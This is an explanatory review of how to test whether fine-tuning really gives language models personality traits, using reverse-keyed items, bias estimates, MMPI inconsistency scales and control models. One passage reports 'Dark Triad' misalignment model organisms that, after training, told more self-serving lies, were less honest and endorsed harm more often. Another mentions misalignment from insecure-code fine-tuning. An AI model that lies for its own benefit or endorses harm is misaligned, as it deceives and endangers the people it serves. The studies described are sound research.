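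The loss of repeatability could increase contradictions. If a model sometimes answers 1 and sometimes 5 to the same item for the same persona, it will occasionally agree with two opposite items by chance. Costa and Vicente counted large swings on a different questionnaire, which covers moral values and uses a scale from 0 to 5. The insecure GPT-4o's highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and item, compared with two for the secure model and none for the original.

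Contradictions of this kind would differ from yes-saying because random swings should average out over the ten repetitions, while a general tendency to agree should not. Calculating F and R for each persona from the averaged answers would separate the two, and comparing these scores with those from single runs would show how much of the contradiction is noise. Costa and Vicente have released their code and data, so other researchers may be able to do this without running the models again. The analysis would compare the two keys before and after training, though for a model trained on code rather than one trained to have a trait.

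## Do contradictions after fine-tuning mean the model learned only keywords?

Contradictions after fine-tuning don't by themselves show that the model learned only keywords. If a model trained for extraversion agrees with "I am quiet around strangers", it may have learned to agree with any statement about social life. But it may have agreed just as readily before training, or it may now agree with everything. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before and after trait training.

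The closest experiment reworded the questionnaires given to models without trait training and found that the models' answers depended heavily on trait words. Other studies have found that the effects of trait training carry over to new questionnaires, choices and conversations, which is hard to explain if models learn only keywords.

### The argument in three steps

1. A model that has become extraverted should reject "Am quiet around strangers".
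2. After training, the model agrees with it, and also with "Start conversations".
3. Training therefore taught the model to agree with statements about social life and did not make it extraverted.

Step 1 depends on both the item and the training. Some outgoing people are quiet around strangers, and a model trained on dialogues could learn how an extravert talks without learning to describe itself as one. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared the self-reports of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behavior on five tasks and reported a dissociation between the two. Step 1 is safest when the training data consists of questionnaire answers.

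The claim in step 2 should rest on several items, repeated runs and both orders of the response scale, because a single "agree" could be a random slip or a preference for a particular number.

Step 3 is the weakest because it picks one of several possible causes. The proposed mechanism also fits training on questionnaire items better than training on dialogues. If a model trains on questionnaire items and the target answer is nearly always "strongly agree", it can easily link agreement to the words in those items. A model trained on dialogues is never asked to agree with a statement, so even if it learned to use the word "party" more often, it would still have to generalize from using the word to endorsing any statement that contains it.

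Still, keyword learning is a reasonable suspicion. Rajput and colleagues point out that word-counting programs can guess a writer's individual traits with 60–80% accuracy, so a model fine-tuned on texts labeled with traits could learn to rely on keywords. Their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 may have done this with one student's essay. The student had enjoyed a night out but complained that living at home made it hard to go out. The model labeled the student extraverted, but the data set's label was introverted. Rajput and colleagues attribute the error to phrases such as "had a blast". However, this is only one essay, and the model was judging someone else's text, not describing itself.

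A change in vocabulary can also look like a change in personality. In *UPLex*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a word list from 200 sample answers per trait, half of them high in the trait and half low. A word gained a point each time it appeared in a high answer and lost one each time it appeared in a low answer. Without any retraining, they then raised or lowered the probability of each word according to its score while a model was writing. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Across six models, moving this adjustment from its lowest to its highest setting raised the average trait rating by 0.3 to 0.75 points. The change may not have been purely one of style, though, because making some words more likely can also change what an answer says.

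### Rival explanations and their predictions

At least four other explanations fit a model that agrees with both statements:

- The contradiction was there before training.
- Training raised agreement with everything.
- The model became more extraverted but can't read the reversal.
- The two items don't truly conflict.

Five kinds of item help to tell these apart. For a model trained to be extraverted, they could be:

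- **Forward-keyed with trait words:** "Talk to a lot of different people at parties".
- **Reversed by a negation:** "Don't talk a lot".
- **Reversed by an opposite word:** "Am quiet around strangers".
- **Forward-keyed without trait words:** "Take charge", one of the 20 IPIP Extraversion statements in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025). It mentions neither talking nor company.
- **From an untrained trait, with both keys:** the Conscientiousness items "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy".

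The table shows how agreement with each kind of item should change from before training to after it.

| What happened | Forward, trait words | Reversed by negation | Reversed by opposite word | Forward, no trait words | Untrained trait, both keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model learned the trait | up | down | down | up | same |
| It learned to agree with the trait's topic | up | up | up | same | same |
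| It learned which words belong to each end of the trait | up | up | down | same | same |
| The contradiction was there before training | same or up | same or down | same or down | same or up | same |
| Training raised agreement with everything | up | up | up | up | up |
| The model learned the trait but misses "not" | up | up | down | up | same |
| It learned the trait, but the two items don't conflict | up | down | same on the item in question | up | same |

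Keyword learning and general yes-saying can't be told apart on the first three kinds of item. The untrained trait distinguishes them, because keyword learning should increase the bias estimate only on the trained trait, while yes-saying should increase it on every trait.

The choice of untrained trait matters, however. Agreeableness items are also about people, so a model that has learned to agree with social words might agree with more of those too. Conscientiousness items share less vocabulary with Extraversion items. Training one trait can also actually change another. If it does, agreement with the second trait's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should move in opposite directions, whereas yes-saying would raise both.

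The third row is a more sophisticated kind of keyword learning that works like the word list in *UPLex*. A model that links "party" to agreement and "quiet" to disagreement would reject "Am quiet around strangers" without being extraverted in any deeper sense. It would wrongly agree with "Don't talk a lot", because "talk" counts toward agreement. So the item in the original argument can't detect this kind of keyword learning.

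A model that has become extraverted but overlooks "not" makes the same mistakes on reversed items as a model that learned only keywords. Only forward-keyed items without trait words can distinguish the two. Testing how well the model handles negation before fine-tuning isn't enough, because fine-tuning can damage this ability. Sullivan found in *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners* that models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another learned to ignore a negation placed in front of a sentence.

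### Hiding the trait words

Forward-keyed items without trait words are hard to write, since an item has to say something about the trait. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to write them for whole questionnaires in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They rewrote every item of the BFI-44 to make the trait less obvious, while keeping each item's scoring direction. They did the same with the PVQ-40, which measures ten basic values such as power and benevolence.

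| Original BFI-44 item | Trait and key | Rewritten item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| is talkative | Extraversion, forward | keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say |
| is outgoing, sociable | Extraversion, forward | leaves a party with three new phone numbers |
| tends to be quiet | Extraversion, reverse | can share a long car ride without feeling any need to fill the silence |
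| is relaxed, handles stress well | Neuroticism, reverse | sleeps soundly the night before a big exam or presentation |

Song and colleagues gave both versions to eight open-weight models: Gemma3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion), Qwen3 (30 and 235 billion), and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They presented the response scale in both orders and averaged each model's two answers.

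Their main measure, eta-squared (η²), is the share of the variance in a model's item scores that the trait labels explain:

η² = Σ nₜ(mₜ − m)² / Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Here xᵢ is the recoded score of item i, mₜ is the mean score of the nₜ items that measure trait t, and m is the mean score of all the items. If all items within each trait have the same recoded score, and the scores differ between traits, η² is 1. Assigning the trait labels at random gives an expected η² of (K − 1)/(N − 1) for K traits and N items, which is 4/43 ≈ 0.093 for the BFI-44 and 9/39 ≈ 0.231 for the PVQ-40.

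A model that agrees with everything, answering 5 to all 44 BFI items, has an η² of only about 0.04 under the standard key, because its recoded scores within every trait are a mix of 5s and 1s. But a low η² doesn't prove that a model contradicts itself, because anything that spreads out the scores within a trait lowers η².

| | BFI-44 | PVQ-40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean η², original items | .492 | .526 |
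| Mean η², rewritten items | .241 | .432 |
| Expected by chance | .093 | .231 |
| Share of the above-chance part lost | 63% | 32% |
| Models in which η² fell | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| p-value for the change | .004 | .078 |

Hiding the trait words in the BFI-44 removed well over half of the above-chance structure. In four of the eight models, the remaining structure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random grouping of the items.

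The PVQ-40 result is weaker, possibly because the rewriting didn't hide the values well. Song and colleagues asked the models which trait or value each item measured and scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed items and false alarms. After the rewriting, the mean fell from .85 to .68 on the BFI-44 but only from .70 to .63 on the PVQ-40, so the models could still recognize most of the PVQ-40 values they had recognized before.

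The rewritten items may also explain some of the drop on the BFI-44. Many sociable people don't leave parties with three new phone numbers, so that item is harder to agree with than "is outgoing, sociable". If rewriting made some items for a trait much harder to agree with and others easier, the scores would spread out even for a respondent with a perfectly stable personality. Many rewritten items also describe sleep, travel or other experiences that a language model doesn't have. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting.

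Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. This part of their study is the most similar to a comparison of models before and after trait training.

| Mean η² | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PVQ-40, original | .417 | .613 |
| PVQ-40, rewritten | .453 | .447 |
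| BFI-44, original | .379 | .361 |
| BFI-44, rewritten | .192 | .163 |

(They used a different answering method here, so these values aren't comparable with the ones above.)

On the PVQ-40, instruction tuning made answers more consistent within each value only when the wording made the value easy to recognize, which roughly fits the keyword argument. The gain was smaller on rewritten items in all four pairs, but with four pairs even a unanimous result only reaches p = .0625. Rewording had its clearest effect on the BFI-44 and a weaker one on the PVQ-40, yet instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the BFI-44. On its original items, η² rose in two pairs and fell in two.

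### Questionnaire answers and real replies

If a questionnaire measures something stable in a model, the model's replies to ordinary users should reflect it too. Song and colleagues tested this with 520 replies to 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice forums. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in short personality and values questionnaires. A reply counts as agreeable, for example, if people who scored higher on agreeableness tended to rate it as closer to their own thinking.

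Song and colleagues ranked the five traits by the average log-probability that a model assigned to the replies matching each trait, then compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaire. The BFI-44 and its ten-item version agreed well, with a mean rank correlation of .77. The BFI-44 and the reply probabilities agreed much less, with a mean of .26 and a correlation of −.50 in two of the eight models. The trait labels also explained no more of the variance in reply probabilities than random labels would.

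However, the failure to find personality traits in the models' replies may be partly due to a weakness of the test. Song and colleagues ran a similar analysis on people's ratings of the replies to check that the method could detect anything. The analysis detected the ten values (η² of .084, compared with .023 when there is no structure), but the result for the five traits wasn't significant (.032 compared with .018).

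Rewriting the BFI-44 items raised the mean correlation between questionnaire scores and models' replies from .26 to .46. This makes sense if obvious trait words prompt a model to give a flattering or expected answer that has little to do with how it replies to users.

The study also included a simple form of induction, in which the prompt gave the model an age, gender, education level or political orientation. The resulting shifts in PVQ-40 values resembled real differences between groups of people, with a mean cosine similarity of .60. The mean similarity for reply probabilities was −.03. A prompt can evidently change questionnaire answers convincingly without changing replies to match.

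This evidence shows that ordinary models already rely on trait words. If a model trained to have a trait also relies on them, it may have done so before the training. None of the evidence involved training a trait into a model, so it can't show what such training teaches.

### Evidence that trait training goes beyond wording

Keyword learning should be easiest when a model is trained directly on questionnaire answers. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, targeting Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. They fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on as few as 36 statements with extreme answers.

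The researchers adjusted the statements so that half of the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree". A model that agreed with everything would get half of them wrong, and a model that agreed with every statement about manipulation would probably do little better. They also trained "light" versions on the same statements with the opposite answers. Both versions were trained on the same words, so exposure to those words can't explain why they moved in different directions.

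The main test was a 27-item questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. Models trained for Machiavellianism scored 4.22 out of 5 on that trait, and untrained models scored 2.73. Averaged across all three traits, the light versions scored 1.89 and the untrained models 2.73. These results are strong evidence that the models had not just memorized answers or learned to agree with any statement on the trait's topic. They are weaker evidence that the models had not learned a list of words for each end of the trait, because a new questionnaire about manipulation probably uses similar words.

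The behavioral tests are further removed from the training items:

| Measure | Untrained models | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses harm that both main moral standards in the test reject | 22.3% | 54.0% (Machiavellian) |
| Tells a lie that benefits itself, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.62 (narcissistic) |
| Is honest when this helps someone else, out of 3 chances | 2.41 | 1.81 (narcissistic) |

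A tendency to answer "yes" could raise the first number if "yes" meant taking the harmful action, but it doesn't easily explain why lying increased while honesty decreased.

Some doubt remains because all the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained for narcissism or psychopathy. The traits may really overlap, but a remaining tendency to agree with items would produce the same result if a larger share of the Machiavellianism items were forward-keyed. The models had also overfitted to short answers and become generally worse at following instructions. The study therefore shows that training transferred to new ratings and choices, but not to ordinary conversation.

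In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) did test conversation. They trained a small network that turns five target scores, each from 0 to 100, into a sequence of vectors. A language model receives these vectors ahead of its normal input, so the prompt doesn't have to name the trait. The training data combined about 46,000 dialogue examples with answers to the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. A further round of training made the conversations more natural.

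They then tested with two questionnaires not used in training, one of which was the BFI-2. Target and measured scores correlated at .97 to .99, with a typical error of 9 to 12 points out of 100. Because the BFI-2 is balanced, just agreeing with more statements about a trait can't produce this result. But the BFI-2 is the successor to one of the training questionnaires, so a model that had learned only keywords for each end of a trait might also do well.

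In the conversation test, two copies of a model with different target scores talked for ten turns, and people judged which showed more of a given trait. They chose correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 73.3% when the scores were stated in the prompt instead, and 71.2% and 69.9% for two other methods that learned from the same dialogues but no questionnaire answers. Trait training clearly affects free conversation, but not by much more than a prompt does. Human judges may also be responding to vocabulary, as the rating model in the *UPLex* experiment might have been.

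Cho and colleagues add that they included questionnaire answers in the training data because dialogue alone gave the model only a weak representation of the target scores. If so, a dialogue-trained model that contradicts itself on a questionnaire may have learned the trait weakly rather than learning only keywords.

*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) sets out a sequence of tests for activation steering. It starts with internal features that distinguish high-trait from low-trait behavior, checks whether they respond to paraphrases, and then measures their effects in new situations and on broader social abilities. The same sequence would suit fine-tuned models, because a change that depends on particular words should fail at the paraphrase step.

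### What a measurement before training adds

Suppose two models have the same Extraversion answers after training, F = 4.5 and R = 3.3, so each agrees on average with both kinds of item. Their answers before training could have been very different.

| | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models after training | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Model A before training | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
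| Model B before training | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | −0.1 |

Model A gave contradictory answers before training, and its bias toward agreeing hasn't changed. Training raised its agreement with forward-keyed items and lowered its agreement with reverse-keyed ones, as it should if the model learned the trait. Model B answered consistently before training. Training then raised its agreement with both kinds of item by a full point and left its trait estimate unchanged. The keyword argument is wrong about model A and may be right about model B, but the answers they gave after training aren't enough to distinguish the two models.

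Without a baseline, contradictions after fine-tuning are weak evidence that the model learned only keywords, because some models contradict themselves on about a quarter of opposite-worded pairs even with no trait training.

Even a total score from before training can help show whether a contradiction is new. The 8B model that Li and colleagues trained for *BIG5-CHAT* scored 4.1 for high Neuroticism before training, so R was at most about 3.5. If its later score of 3.5 came from answering 5 to every item, R rose to 5, and most of the contradiction was new.

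A baseline for the trained trait alone makes the inference moderately strong because it shows whether the contradiction is new. But a new contradiction could also come from general yes-saying, damage to the model's handling of negation, or fine-tuning itself, whatever the data. Training a second model on neutral text in the same format would help rule out that last cause.

The keyword explanation is convincing if the bias grows on the trained trait but not on the others or in the neutrally trained model, and if agreement with forward-keyed items without trait words doesn't rise. Even then, the model may have learned more than keywords. If training raises agreement with forward-keyed items (F) by 1.2 and with reverse-keyed items (R) by 0.4, the bias estimate grows by 0.8, but the trait estimate also grows by 0.4. Such a model has learned to agree with items about the topic and may also have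 become somewhat more extraverted.

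## How can reverse-keyed scoring expose a fake trait?

A model's answers to forward-keyed items can rise because it shows more of the trait or because it agrees more with any statement. Its raw answers to reverse-keyed items fall in the first case and rise in the second.

F is always the sum of the trait estimate and the bias estimate, so any rise in F splits exactly into two parts. Writing Δ for the value after training minus the value before it:

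change in trait estimate = (ΔF − ΔR)/2

change in bias estimate = (ΔF + ΔR)/2

ΔF = change in trait estimate + change in bias estimate

If the bias estimate accounts for most of ΔF, the rise in the questionnaire score is fake. The test catches a fake trait only when the model's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items contradict each other, so a model that has learned the right answers to both will pass.

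### The procedure

1. Choose a balanced scale, such as the BFI-2.
2. Ask every item before and after training, with the same instructions, response scale and chat arrangement both times. Leave the trait's name out of the prompt, or the test will measure the prompt as well as the training.
3. Report F and R separately, from raw answers.
4. Calculate the changes in the trait and bias estimates.
5. Do the same for traits that the training didn't target.
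6. Fine-tune a control model on neutral data with the same recipe, and put it through steps 2 to 5.

Mistakes in step 3 can reverse a conclusion. *Probable but Not Valid* corrects two scoring errors in the earlier audit. On "I usually resist new ideas", the audit compared a recoded human mean of 4.14 with a raw mean of 1.97 for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, although the raw human mean was 1.86. With consistent recoding, gpt-5.4-mini dropped from first of 37 models to tenth of 36 in the audit's ranking of how closely models resemble human respondents.

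The audit had also put gpt-5.4-mini's yes-saying 1.29 human standard deviations above people's, but the difference is only 0.21 when calculated from raw answers with the right index. If a paper publishes F and R, readers can find such an error with simple arithmetic.

The control model in step 6 matters because fine-tuning can change how a model uses a response scale, regardless of what the training data contain. In Costa and Vicente's experiment with GPT-4o, 19% of the original model's answers to the moral values questionnaire were at the ends of the scale, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Without the model trained on secure code as a control, the whole increase from 19% to 73% would look like an effect of the insecure code.

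On the BFI-44, training on secure code left the share of extreme answers almost unchanged. The control model therefore has to answer the same questionnaire as the trained one.

### Two models with the same forward-keyed score

Suppose a developer tries two training methods to make a model more extraverted, producing models A and B. The original model has F = 3.4 and R = 3.0. F rises to 4.6 in both new models, but R falls to 1.6 in model A and rises to 4.2 in model B.

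| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| R | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Trait estimate | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Bias estimate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Score, forward-keyed items only | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Score, one-fifth reverse-keyed | 3.32 | 4.56 | 4.04 |
| Score, half reverse-keyed | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Both models score 4.6 on a test with only forward-keyed items, a rise of 1.2. Adding reverse-keyed items separates the change in trait from the change in bias. Model A's trait estimate rose by 1.3 and its bias estimate fell by 0.1, while model B's trait estimate didn't change and its bias estimate rose by 1.2.

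A few reverse-keyed items don't solve the problem. On a scale where one item in five is reverse-keyed, like the BFI-44's Openness scale, model B's score is

0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × (6 − 4.2) = 4.04

The score was 3.32 before training, so it rose by 0.72 even though the trait hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the total could easily report a moderate success.

The balanced total correctly shows no gain for model B, but it would also show no gain for a model that the training hadn't affected. Only the separate means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items show that model B now agrees with nearly everything on the scale.

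Steps 5 and 6 help explain where model B's bias came from. Suppose the bias estimates rise as follows:

| Rise in bias estimate | Extraversion (trained) | Conscientiousness (untrained) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model B | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Control model | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The control model's rise of 0.3 is the effect of fine-tuning as such. Model B's Conscientiousness bias rose by 0.1 more than that, which is a slight general increase in agreement from the trait training. The remaining 0.8 appears only on the trained trait:

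(1.2 − 0.4) − (0.3 − 0.3) = 0.8

This points to a keyword-level change more than to a general tendency to agree. The gain in Extraversion is fake in both cases, but the developer would need a different fix for each.

### The inconsistency scales of the MMPI

Clinical psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, is a questionnaire for assessing personality and mental disorders. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 true-or-false statements, and two of its scales check for inconsistent answers.

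According to University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) detects random answering with 47 pairs of items whose content is either similar or opposite, while True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) detects yes-saying and no-saying with 20 pairs of opposites. Three of the 20 pairs count in both directions, which fits the 23 scored response combinations in Temple's *True Response Inconsistency Scale (TRIN, MMPI)* (2018), 14 for answering "true" to both items and nine for answering "false" to both. Temple stresses that TRIN measures only a tendency toward one answer, not inconsistency as such.

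Both scales use T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference group. A VRIN score above 80 makes the profile uninterpretable, and a TRIN score above 80 indicates a fixed way of responding. TRIN scores include a "T" or an "F" to show whether the responses lean toward "true" or "false".

A respondent who always answers "true" can do fairly well on VRIN, because giving the same answer to two similar items is consistent. Only the pairs of opposite items count against them. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that in June 2023 GPT-3.5 had a normal VRIN score of 61 but a TRIN score of 120, the maximum, and that 77% of its answers were "true".

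The study interpreted the rest of the profile anyway, partly because other indicators suggested that GPT-3.5 hadn't answered at random. But a normal VRIN score is no evidence against yes-saying. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), in a discussion of self-reports by language models, sets out the clinical rule of reading the validity scales first and treating the profile as uninterpretable if they fail. The equivalent for a trained trait would be to look at the bias estimate before the trait score.

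*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) followed the rule only partly. It adapted the MMPI-2 to test how well language models take on described personalities. The study excluded Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time, from its reliability analysis because of the model's TRIN score. For the other models, it used VRIN. Internal consistency began to decline at a VRIN score of about 60 and was untrustworthy above the usual cut-off of 80.

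Vasiliuk and colleagues report TRIN only as the reason for excluding Falcon, so a milder tendency to answer "true" in another model could have gone unnoticed. Falcon still appears in their later results, scoring between 57 and 64 (50 is average) on 13 of the 15 content scales, including Anger, Cynicism and Obsessiveness. They suggest that instruction tuning may have amplified some of these traits. Yes-saying is a simpler explanation if "true" counts toward the trait on most of the items.

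Falcon's scores on two other MMPI scales, L and K, support that reading. These scales are meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably, and "false" is the scored answer on 44 of their 45 items. A model that almost always answers "true" will therefore seem unusually frank. Falcon scored 38 on L and 36 on K, well below average on both.

The reference group is also a problem. Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated T-scores from the answers of 41 language models, because models and people have very different averages. If they did the same for VRIN, a score of 80 means three standard deviations above the average model, not the average person, so a weakness that most models share would count as normal.

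### Choosing an index

For a test before and after training, the bias estimate is the most useful single number. It works for one model, shows the direction of the bias, and uses the same units as the trait estimate. But it can miss contradictions in opposite directions because they cancel out. Suppose a model strongly agrees with both statements in three opposite pairs and strongly disagrees with both in three others. F and R are both 3 and the bias estimate is 0, although the model contradicted itself on all six pairs.

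Counting contradictory pairs catches this case. It works best with items that are close opposites. For example, *If Gordon Allport was right* takes this pair from the NEO-PI-R, a commercial Big Five questionnaire: "I do not get much pleasure from chatting with people" and "I really enjoy talking to people".

It helps to count double endorsements and double rejections separately. Their difference works roughly like TRIN and their sum roughly like VRIN. In the example with six contradictory pairs, the difference is 0 and the sum is 6.

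The correlation between F and R is calculated across models, so it is undefined for one model and very imprecise for a few. Even with the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, the correlation of +.68 for Neuroticism has a 95% confidence interval from +.51 to +.80. With ten models, the same correlation would have an interval from about +.09 to +.92.

| Index | What it needs | What it misses |
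| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias estimate | Several items of each key | Contradictions in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Count of contradictory pairs | Close opposites, and a human rate for the same pairs | Neutral answers to both items, and how strong each contradiction is |
| Correlation of F and R | Dozens of models | Whether any particular model contradicts itself |
| VRIN | The MMPI's many item pairs and a suitable reference group | Much of a consistent tendency to say "true" |
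| TRIN | The MMPI's opposite pairs and a suitable reference group | Random answering, if double "true" and double "false" answers offset each other |

VRIN and TRIN belong to the MMPI, so a developer who has trained a Big Five trait can't simply add them. Fong, Ho and Lam (2010) note in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses* that both are often too long to include in other surveys. They recommend adding a few items unlikely to receive the same answer. A balanced scale already contains such items.

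### Why a high alpha doesn't rule out a fake trait

On a scale with only forward-keyed items, response bias raises Cronbach's alpha just as a trait does, so a high alpha doesn't show that the scale measures something real.

Imagine a group of models that don't differ in Extraversion at all. They differ only in response bias, which accounts for half of the variance in each answer, while noise accounts for the other half. Any two forward-keyed items then correlate at .5. Using the standardized formula for alpha, with k items and an average correlation of r̄:

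α = k r̄/(1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Ten forward-keyed items give

α = 10 × 0.5/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

Most psychologists would call this alpha excellent, even though the scale has not measured Extraversion. Now suppose the same models, with the same biases, answer a version in which five of the items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones. After recoding, the 20 pairs with the same key still correlate at +.5, but the 25 pairs with opposite keys correlate at −.5. The average correlation is about −.056, and alpha falls to −1.1.

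Fong and colleagues had derived this effect for people long before Meyer and colleagues found it in language models.

Fong and colleagues' data also show that a low alpha on a mixed scale can be misleading. In a survey of Hong Kong adolescents, a mental health scale with one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item had an alpha of only 0.33. They estimated that 4–8% of respondents gave fixed answers and up to 11% answered at random. After accounting for both groups, they found that alpha among the attentive respondents could have been as high as 0.66. So a developer shouldn't drop the reverse-keyed items just because alpha improves without them.

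The high alphas in *MindShift* call for the same caution. Vasiliuk and colleagues found values of around 0.8 for most models and took them as support for using the MMPI with language models. But they used TRIN only to exclude Falcon, so they can't say how much of that consistency came from a milder preference for "true" or "false" in the remaining models.

### Near the ends of the scale

When the trait estimate is above 3, the bias estimate can be at most 5 minus the trait estimate. Model A has a trait estimate of 4.5, so its bias estimate can't exceed 0.5, and the low value of 0.1 adds little information. The trait estimate alone implies that F is at least 4 and R is at most 2, so the model can't be agreeing on average with both kinds of item.

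Model B's trait estimate of 3.2 is compatible with any bias estimate from −1.8 to +1.8. The check is most informative for scores near the middle of the scale, like this one, because a 3.2 may come from a mildly extraverted model or from one that agrees with nearly everything.

The limit can also make bias seem to shrink during training. Suppose that after training, a model has an underlying trait level of 4.5 and bias of 1. The response equation gives F = 5.5, but answers stop at 5, so F is recorded as 5. R is 2.5. The formulas then give a trait estimate of 4.25 and a bias estimate of 0.75, both too low by 0.25. If the bias was also 1 before training, when the trait was near the midpoint, it will appear to have fallen by a quarter even though it did not change.

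More extreme answering can create an apparent gain in the trait. If a model with F = 4 and R = 2 starts using the ends of the scale, it may reach F = 5 and R = 1. The trait estimate rises from 4 to 5 and the bias estimate stays at 0, although the model still agrees and disagrees with the same items. Costa and Vicente found a large increase in extreme answers after harmful fine-tuning, so this could affect real results. Untrained traits are a useful check because more extreme answering should also move their scores further from 3, each in the direction it already leaned.

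### One model is one respondent

Researchers studying people can estimate uncertainty from the differences between hundreds of respondents, but a developer testing one trained model has only one respondent. Sühr and colleagues discuss whether a language model should count as an individual or as a population, with each answer coming from a new person, and they found no agreement in earlier work. Repeating a questionnaire doesn't necessarily produce a population. When they gave models the BFI-2 without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

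The items are one usable source of uncertainty. Calculate the change in each item's raw answer, then the standard deviation of those changes among the forward-keyed items (s_F) and among the reverse-keyed ones (s_R). With n_F and n_R items, the standard error of the change in either estimate is

SE = ½ √(s_F²/n_F + s_R²/n_R)

On a BFI-2 scale with six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items, standard deviations of 0.8 give a standard error of 0.23 and a 95% interval of about ±0.5. Model B's bias rose by 1.2, clearly more than the choice of items would explain. Model A's fell by 0.1, which could easily be chance. Balancing the keys also reduces the standard error. If all items are equally noisy, the formula gives a ten-item scale with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items a standard error 25% larger than one with five of each.

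Paraphrases show whether a result depends on the exact wording. A developer should average the paraphrases of each item before using the formula, because ten versions of twelve items don't amount to 120 independent items. Some versions should avoid obvious trait words, because paraphrases that keep them are a weak test. An embedding model used by Song and colleagues assigned 77–81% of standard questionnaire items to the right trait or value, compared with 11–26% of the replies to real questions.

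Fine-tuning usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe can produce somewhat different models. Measuring this variation requires repeated training runs, not just more items or paraphrases. Suppose three runs raise the bias estimate by 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The average rise is 0.8, but the 95% interval is about −0.3 to 1.9, so even this sizable rise is inconclusive. The control model also needs repeated runs.

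Costa and Vicente's analysis of a model's internal activations used one training run per condition, so their intervals describe variation between sets of personas with the three models held fixed. Unlike a claim about one released model, a claim about a training method needs repeated runs.

### When the reverse-keyed items are the problem

Reverse-keyed items may work less well than forward-keyed ones even for an unbiased respondent. *Probable but Not Valid* compared models' answers with people's using a measure of divergence that is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After correct recoding, gpt-5.4-mini diverged from people by 0.243 on forward-keyed items and 0.356 on reverse-keyed ones. The study's 14 decision models, which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text, all did worse on reverse-keyed items too.

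Microsoft-Decision-1 had the largest gap, with 0.145 on forward-keyed items and 0.551 on reverse-keyed ones. Without recoding, the reverse-keyed figure fell to 0.291, a closer fit to the human data. This suggests that the model often answered reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed. Poor items can't be the whole explanation, because another decision model had a gap of only about 0.04 on the same items.

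Comparing answers before and after training removes one common flaw. If a reverse-keyed item is so mild that almost any respondent agrees with it, the extra agreement is there both times and cancels out of ΔR. The comparison doesn't help with an item that responds only weakly to the trait. Suppose the reverse-keyed items respond half as strongly as the forward-keyed ones, and training genuinely raises Extraversion by 1.2 points. F rises by 1.2 but R falls by only 0.6, so

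change in trait estimate = (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.9

change in bias estimate = (1.2 − 0.6)/2 = 0.3

In this case, a quarter of a real gain looks like bias. A developer can check for this problem by telling the untrained model to answer as a highly extraverted person. If R barely falls, the model or the items are unsuited to the test, and a small fall in R after training isn't good evidence of a fake trait.

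### What correcting for bias leaves open

Model B's actual means were 4.6 for forward-keyed items and 4.2 for reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting its estimated bias of 1.4 gives corrected means of 3.2 and 2.8, which look like the answers of a mildly extraverted respondent who reads every item carefully.

The correction removes the inflation that bias caused in the score. It doesn't make the model's answers coherent or show that the model would act mildly extraverted in a conversation. Model A's trait estimate needs almost no correction, but that only means its answers follow the scoring key. A developer who wants to claim that model A has become extraverted still has to test its behaviour outside the questionnaire.

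## Can a model pass the reverse-keyed check without having the trait?

A model can pass the check without having the trait. It can agree with "Start conversations" and reject "Have little to say" because it is outgoing in most of what it writes, or only because it can tell which answers an extravert would give. F and R are the same in both cases, and so are the trait and bias estimates. Some models can produce a perfect set of answers on request, and a developer can also train a model directly on those answers.

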